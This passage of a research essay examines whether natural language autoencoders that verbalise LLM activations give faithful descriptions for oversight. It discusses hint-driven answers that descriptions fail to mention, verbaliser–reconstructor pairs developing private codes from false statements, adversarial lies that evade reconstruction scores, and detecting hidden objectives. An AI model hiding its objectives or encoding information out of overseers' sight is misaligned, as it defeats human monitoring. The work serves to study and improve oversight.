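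The verbaliser may not have caused all of the loss. The linear probe read the activation directly and did little better, so some of the details may never have reached that activation. A description can also fail to rule out a false account because it omits something, even if everything it says is true. The line-ups show that a reader can't rely much on the descriptions to choose between similar accounts, but they don't test whether the reader would notice if the verbaliser made up a false claim.

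Denamganaï considered whether the verbaliser and reconstructor had a private convention that outsiders couldn't read. If they did, Qwen's own reconstructor should have got more information from the descriptions than Gemma's reconstructor did. It was no better at separating true accounts from false ones, and it was worse at identifying conversations. With descriptions from Gemma's verbaliser, Gemma's reconstructor gained 12.2 percentage points more than Qwen's when the true account kept its original wording. The difference reversed when the account was paraphrased, which Denamganaï couldn't explain. A private convention may therefore make Gemma's descriptions harder for outsiders to read, but neither reconstructor could reliably separate true accounts from false ones.

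Two other methods of reading activations didn't close the gap. An activation oracle for Gemma, prompted with "Describe this text.", gave the judge a gain of 19%, and lists of words from the logit lens gave at most 7%. The comparison is a little unfair to the oracle, because it was trained to answer specific questions and its training didn't include activations from that layer.

### Whether a hint caused the answer

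Oversight most needs facts that the transcript doesn't settle, and Denamganaï tested one such fact with multiple-choice questions. Each model answered with a single letter, once without a hint and once with each of four hints. The hints were a professor's opinion, a block of data listing the answer, the code of a hidden grading function, and a statement giving the answer as information obtained through unauthorised access.

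Suppose the model answers B without a hint, but answers D when a professor suggests D. The hint caused the answer. In a matching control, the professor suggests B and the model answers B, as it would have anyway. The two transcripts look alike because in each one the model gives the answer the professor suggested. Only the run without a hint, which no reader saw, shows whether the hint changed the answer.

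A reader who knew the correct answers could use them as a shortcut, because hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, while the model's own answers were usually right. On one of the two sets of questions, this shortcut alone scored 0.82. Denamganaï therefore also scored the readers on cases where every hint was wrong, which makes the shortcut useless.

No method of reading the descriptions gained more than 8%. None of the verbalisers' 465 descriptions of Qwen's activations or 630 descriptions of Gemma's mentioned a hint. They described the question, its subject and the fact that an answer was due. Yet a linear probe could detect from the same activations whether the hint had caused the answer, with scores of 0.73 and 0.72 on the two sets of questions for Qwen, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma.

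The probe was trained on labelled examples, so we shouldn't expect an untargeted description to do as well on this question. Denamganaï also chose the position where Qwen's probe worked best, and descriptions of other positions might mention the hint. But someone who doesn't know what to look for can't train a probe, and would have learned nothing about the hint from these descriptions.

Sood found much the same thing in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, using opinion questions, which have no correct answer that could hint at whether the model had been swayed. Some prompts included a stranger's opinion or a statement that most people had chosen a certain option. A simple classifier trained on the words in the NLA descriptions could recover the model's answer almost perfectly, with a score of at least 0.98, and could usually recover which option the prompt had favoured.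 It scored only 0.58 to 0.60 at detecting whether the pressure had changed the answer, about what the answer alone would predict. On the same task, a probe on the activations reached 0.86 when the pressure came from a supposed majority and 0.68 when it came from one person.

The classifier did much better on a separate set of questions about users' opinions, scoring between 0.83 and 0.92. That set contained only 32 distinct claims, so Sood suspects that shared wording made the task easier.

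Sood then tested whether including the missing information would have improved reconstruction. For 200 descriptions, Sood added a sentence stating that the user's opinion had influenced the model, or that it hadn't. Reconstruction was no better with the true sentence than with the false one, and it was worse with either than with an irrelevant sentence. Sood concluded that training did not reward the verbaliser for reporting the influence. This is plausible, but the reconstructor may never have learned what such sentences mean, since verbalisers rarely write them.

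Sood's work also shows that language models can be unreliable judges. Sood added a distinctive word to every description from a run where the pressure had worked, so a judge comparing pairs of descriptions should have been able to choose correctly every time. It chose correctly 43.0% of the time for one NLA and 70.5% for the other. Denamganaï's judges passed a similar check, so this problem probably doesn't explain the line-up results.

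### Good reconstruction from false descriptions

An experiment by Zhang and Turner, which Denamganaï also discusses, provides the most direct evidence that reconstruction doesn't require truth. They gave one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B the usual warm start and another a warm start on deliberately implausible guesses. By the end of training, the normal NLA explained 70% of the variance and the other explained 68%. A language model judged 7.6% of the normal NLA's claims plausible, compared with 0.7% of the other's.

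During the reinforcement learning stage, the normal NLA's plausibility fell from 21% to 7.6%, while the implausible NLA's rose from 0.08% to 0.7%. Training for reconstruction therefore made the implausible NLA only slightly more truthful and made the normal one less truthful. This may be because the implausible descriptions still contained some useful facts. For example, they usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and their false claims were often about a related subject. The experiment used a fairly small model and little training data, and NLAs for larger models make more accurate claims, but it shows that text can score highly even when it is almost entirely false.

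Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual claims in descriptions from a released Qwen NLA. Let *r*(*d*) be the reconstruction score for a description *d*, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and let *d*′ be the same description with one claim changed to a false alternative. Dingeto counted the claim as *grounded* if the drop

$$\Delta r = r(d) - r(d')$$

exceeded a threshold. The descriptions had an average score of 0.84, but of 1,517 specific claims, only 2.1% were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 raised this to 4.2%. The score survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto hid the content words, so it seems to depend on the general subject more than on particular facts.

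The true percentage is probably higher, since the method detected only 28% of the topics in a check where the activations definitely contained them. Changing one claim at a time can also miss information that the description repeats, because the reconstructor can still get it from another sentence. Even so, the result means that a good overall score is very weak evidence that any particular name or number is right.

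A grounded claim can also be false, because the reconstructor can depend on false claims. Dingeto created small artificial worlds, such as stories written from a template, in which the correct description of every activation was known. In all five runs of standard training, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes that used false statements to carry information. One code used a detail that appeared in the text only after the activation, so it couldn't have described anything the model had read. When Dingeto swapped in a separately trained reconstructor, the share of grounded claims in the coded parts of the descriptions fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while the true claims remained grounded.

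The two kinds of failure need different remedies. In the artificial worlds, the information was in the activation, but the pair expressed it misleadingly. For the released NLA, Dingeto found that many of the specific facts were largely missing from the activation, so a more honest verbaliser could only have left them out.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) described a similar problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* in 2021, before anyone had built an NLA. Suppose an AI system predicts what a security camera will show after a series of actions. Some actions tamper with the camera so that everything looks fine when it isn't. Because the system's predictions depend on the tampering, it may have information about the tampering that the footage doesn't reveal. ARC asked how we could train the system to tell us.

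We might train a *reporter*, a part of the system that answers questions such as whether a diamond in the room is safe. People would supply the correct answers for situations they understand. As *ELK Proposal* explains, two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* answers from what the system has inferred about the room. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the camera footage would believe and gives that answer. They disagree only when the footage would fool a person, and in those cases nobody can supply reliable training answers.

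Belief matching can have the same problem, because it interprets English phrases by when people use them. In this invented example, people watch the camera and say either "safe" or "stolen", and they occasionally make mistakes.

| What has happened | Prior | Chance that people say "safe" | Belief after "safe" | Belief after "stolen" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in place | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.977 | 0.102 |
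| It is gone, and the camera shows this | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.896 |
| It is gone, and the camera has been faked | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.022 | 0.002 |

Suppose that a network sends a vector only when someone has faked the camera. An ideal listener who receives it will be certain that the camera is faked, so the divergence for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability in the last row, about 3.8 nats for "safe" and 6.1 for "stolen". The rule therefore translates the vector as "safe", even though it means the diamond has gone, because people say "safe" when the camera deceives them. We could at least tell from a large divergence that neither word fits. Including people who know about the tampering would correct the translation, but this requires someone who can already recognise the situation.

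The driving game avoided this difficulty because people and networks both had information about their own positions. There is no such shared information about a language model's plans or motives. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

Unlike the training of ARC's reporter, most of an NLA's training rewards reconstruction instead of answers that people accept. *ELK contest submission: route understanding through the human*, an entry in ARC's contest for solutions, similarly proposed making the predictor depend on the reporter's answers. A reporter that only simulated a human would then lose information and make the predictions worse. This is a good reason to expect informative answers, but Dingeto's private codes were informative too, and someone who read them as ordinary English would have believed something false.

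Rewarding variety wouldn't be enough either. ARC's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters for answers that are hard to predict, or that change when the system's internal state changes. A reporter could earn this reward without describing the internal state, by using it as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible.

The NLA's warm start brings back a milder form of the human simulator, because another model's guesses about a text resemble those of a well-informed person. Later training can alter these guesses, but the reconstruction loss doesn't favour claims that are true of the model's computation. The hint experiment is consistent with this, because someone guessing from the text would probably describe the question, but it doesn't show that the verbaliser guesses from the text.

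### Reading for themes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend paying attention to recurring themes in NLA descriptions rather than individual claims, and checking any important finding by another method. Some evidence supports this. In their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 24% of claims about details. Denamganaï's readers were also better at telling true accounts from false ones when the accounts described the kind of exchange than when they described the user's requests.

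But a theme can be correct because it's obvious from the transcript. Šekrst and Geld object that the advice works best where we need it least. Researchers can check an explanation of an ordinary behaviour by steering the model or searching its training data. If they suspect a deployed model of hiding an objective, they may have no independent way to check, so they can only keep reading for themes.

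This objection may be slightly too pessimistic. A description that suggests a hidden objective can lead someone to design a test they wouldn't otherwise have thought of, and sometimes the test will work. Šekrst and Geld themselves propose an easy first check, which is to edit a claim about what a state does and see whether the rebuilt vector changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score provides no support for the claim, and we should mark the claim as unverified. If it does, we can steer the model with the difference between the two vectors and check whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

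They also suggest listing claims about a state's role separately from the words that identify it, and reporting how often checkable claims are false. We should assume that claims we can't check are false at least that often, because we have no reason to expect a verbaliser to be more accurate about a model's motives than about the text it has just read.

### Changing the reward

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) instead rewards the verbaliser for something closer to the truth. The standard reconstructor cannot distinguish between descriptions that fit different sets of activations with the same average. Chen's Flow-NLA models the whole distribution of activations that fit a description, and rewards the verbaliser according to a bound on the probability of the correct activation.

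This is closer to belief matching. If the listener knows the activation exactly, the divergence for a description *d* is −log *p*(*h* | *d*), so the description that makes the activation most probable also has the lowest divergence. Chen reports that, on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, the new reward kept the improvements in usefulness while limiting the growth of unsupported claims and bad writing. This improves on standard training, but it doesn't remove the false claims that the warm start introduced.

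The new reward can't guarantee truth either. Like a reconstruction score, it stays the same under any relabelling that the listener learns to reverse. To prevent this, someone outside the pair has to set what the words mean.

Bazzani and Mossing found that rewarding accurate claims about the text reduced false claims, but this method covers only claims that the text can confirm or refute. Dingeto rewarded the verbaliser for claims that reconstruction depended on. The reward rose because the verbaliser merged and rearranged its sentences, but its individual claims did not improve on a separate check.

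Denamganaï proposes adding a contrastive listener, which would have to choose the true account from similar false ones. If *L*(*c*, *d*) is the score that the listener gives to account *c* after reading description *d*, the penalty could be

$$\max\bigl(0,\; \gamma - L(c_0, d) + \max_k L(c_k, d)\bigr)$$

Here $c_0$ is the true account, the other accounts $c_k$ are false, and γ is the margin by which the true account must beat every false one for the penalty to be zero. This penalty would encourage the verbaliser to include the detail that separates "trademark" from "copyright", which the standard loss doesn't specifically do.

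Nobody has yet reported trying this, and it needs reliable labels. The transcript can provide labels for conversations, but for internal states Denamganaï suggests creating the state deliberately. Researchers could steer a model towards a particular attitude without changing the transcript, so that only a reader of the activations could detect it. They could also give the model an instruction and then remove it from the transcript, or train a model to have a known objective. In each case they would need independent evidence that the state was present. A verbaliser that learned to recognise these planted states might still miss ones that arose naturally.

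### Training the model to be readable

Dingeto changes the model under study instead of its reader. In a method called RECAP, small linear predictors try to recover chosen facts from the model's activations while the model is training. The model then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{predictors}}$$

where *w* controls how much it has to keep those facts easy to read. The correct answers come from outside the model, so the model can't succeed by making its activations agree with a poor description.

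This worked almost perfectly in the artificial worlds. New verbalisers stated the chosen facts correctly nearly every time, the private codes disappeared, and the model's loss on predicting text rose by only 0.001 nats. It worked less well on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model. With 64 chosen words, 44% to 46% of the words that a new verbaliser reported had occurred in the text, compared with 6% for an ordinary model. A newly trained probe was more reliable than the verbaliser. It ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% for the ordinary model.

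The probe also helped detect deliberate deception. Dingeto had an adversary replace a true word in a description with a false one, choosing whichever replacement gave the best reconstruction score. This removed about 87% of the usual penalty for the lie, so the reconstruction score was almost useless for detecting it. The RECAP probe still separated true claims from false ones with a score of 0.95, while the ordinary model's probe scored 0.51, no better than guessing.

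The protection covers only facts that someone has chosen. For other words, the probe did no better than the one for the ordinary model. Keeping 512 words readable raised the loss by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, a much larger increase. The effect faded within a few hundred steps of further training unless the predictors remained in use. RECAP also needs correct labels, so it can't make a model's knowledge of something readable if nobody could check it during training.

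A fact can be readable from a model's activations without influencing the model's behaviour. When Dingeto altered activations containing the chosen facts, the behaviour barely changed. RECAP can therefore show that a claim about stored information is true, but finding out why the model gave its answer requires causal tests.

### Beliefs about causes

The belief-induction criterion could include causes if the listener's belief were about them. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) develops such a theory for explanations between people. The listener starts with a probability distribution over combinations of a *causal model*, which specifies how each variable depends on the others, and the circumstances that might actually hold. Hearing "E because A" rules out every combination in which A didn't contribute to causing E.

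In one example, Bob asks Alice why she is tanned, and she answers that she has been in Rome. Bob can infer that Rome was sunny, because otherwise her trip wouldn't have caused the tan. He also considers why Alice chose this explanation, as a listener does in the rational speech act model.

To measure how good an explanation is, Harding and colleagues ask how much it helps the listener to act. When the listener has no particular decision to make, they use a *manipulation game*, in which the listener picks a variable *X* to change and wins if this changes the fact in question. In a causal model *M*, the reward is

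$$R(X, M) = \sum_u P(u)\,m(X, M, u)$$

where *u* is a possible set of circumstances, and *m* is 1 if changing *X* would change the fact in those circumstances and 0 otherwise. The goodness of an explanation is the listener's expected reward after hearing it minus the expected reward without it.

Suppose that in the hint experiment a model answers D because of a hint, and a reader thinks it equally likely that the model chose D on its own. The reader can alter either the internal state that carries the hint or the one that carries the model's own view, and only one of these will change the answer. Without an explanation, the reader will pick the right one half the time.

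| Description | Reader's chance of success | Goodness |
|---|---|---|
| "It answered D because of the hint" | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| "It is answering a chemistry question" | 0.5 | 0 |
| "It answered D because of its own view" | 0 | −0.5 |

All three descriptions could help a reconstructor identify the activation. The manipulation game distinguishes between them, and it penalises the false explanation because that explanation leaves the reader worse off than having none. For neuralese more generally, we could include the network's causal model in the speaker's state, and count two messages as synonyms only if they induce the same belief about that model.

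Putting this into practice would be difficult. Harding and colleagues assume a cooperative speaker with perfect knowledge of the causes, while a verbaliser receives a single activation and may have learned to invent things. To score its explanations, researchers would have to find the causes by intervening in the network. The Dallas experiment shows that this is possible, but Šekrst and Geld stress that it takes a lot of human effort for each prompt.

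A useful explanation can also be partly false. If the model were described as following the hint out of respect for professors, a reader would still know which state to alter, just as the listener who heard "few" pulled the right lever for a hexagon. Testing the claim about respect would take another experiment, perhaps one that attributed the same hint to somebody else. Similarly, to check the claim that a model suspects it is being tested, researchers would have to find a way to change the suspicion without making the prompt look any less artificial. Otherwise, either the suspicion or the artificial prompt could explain the model's response.
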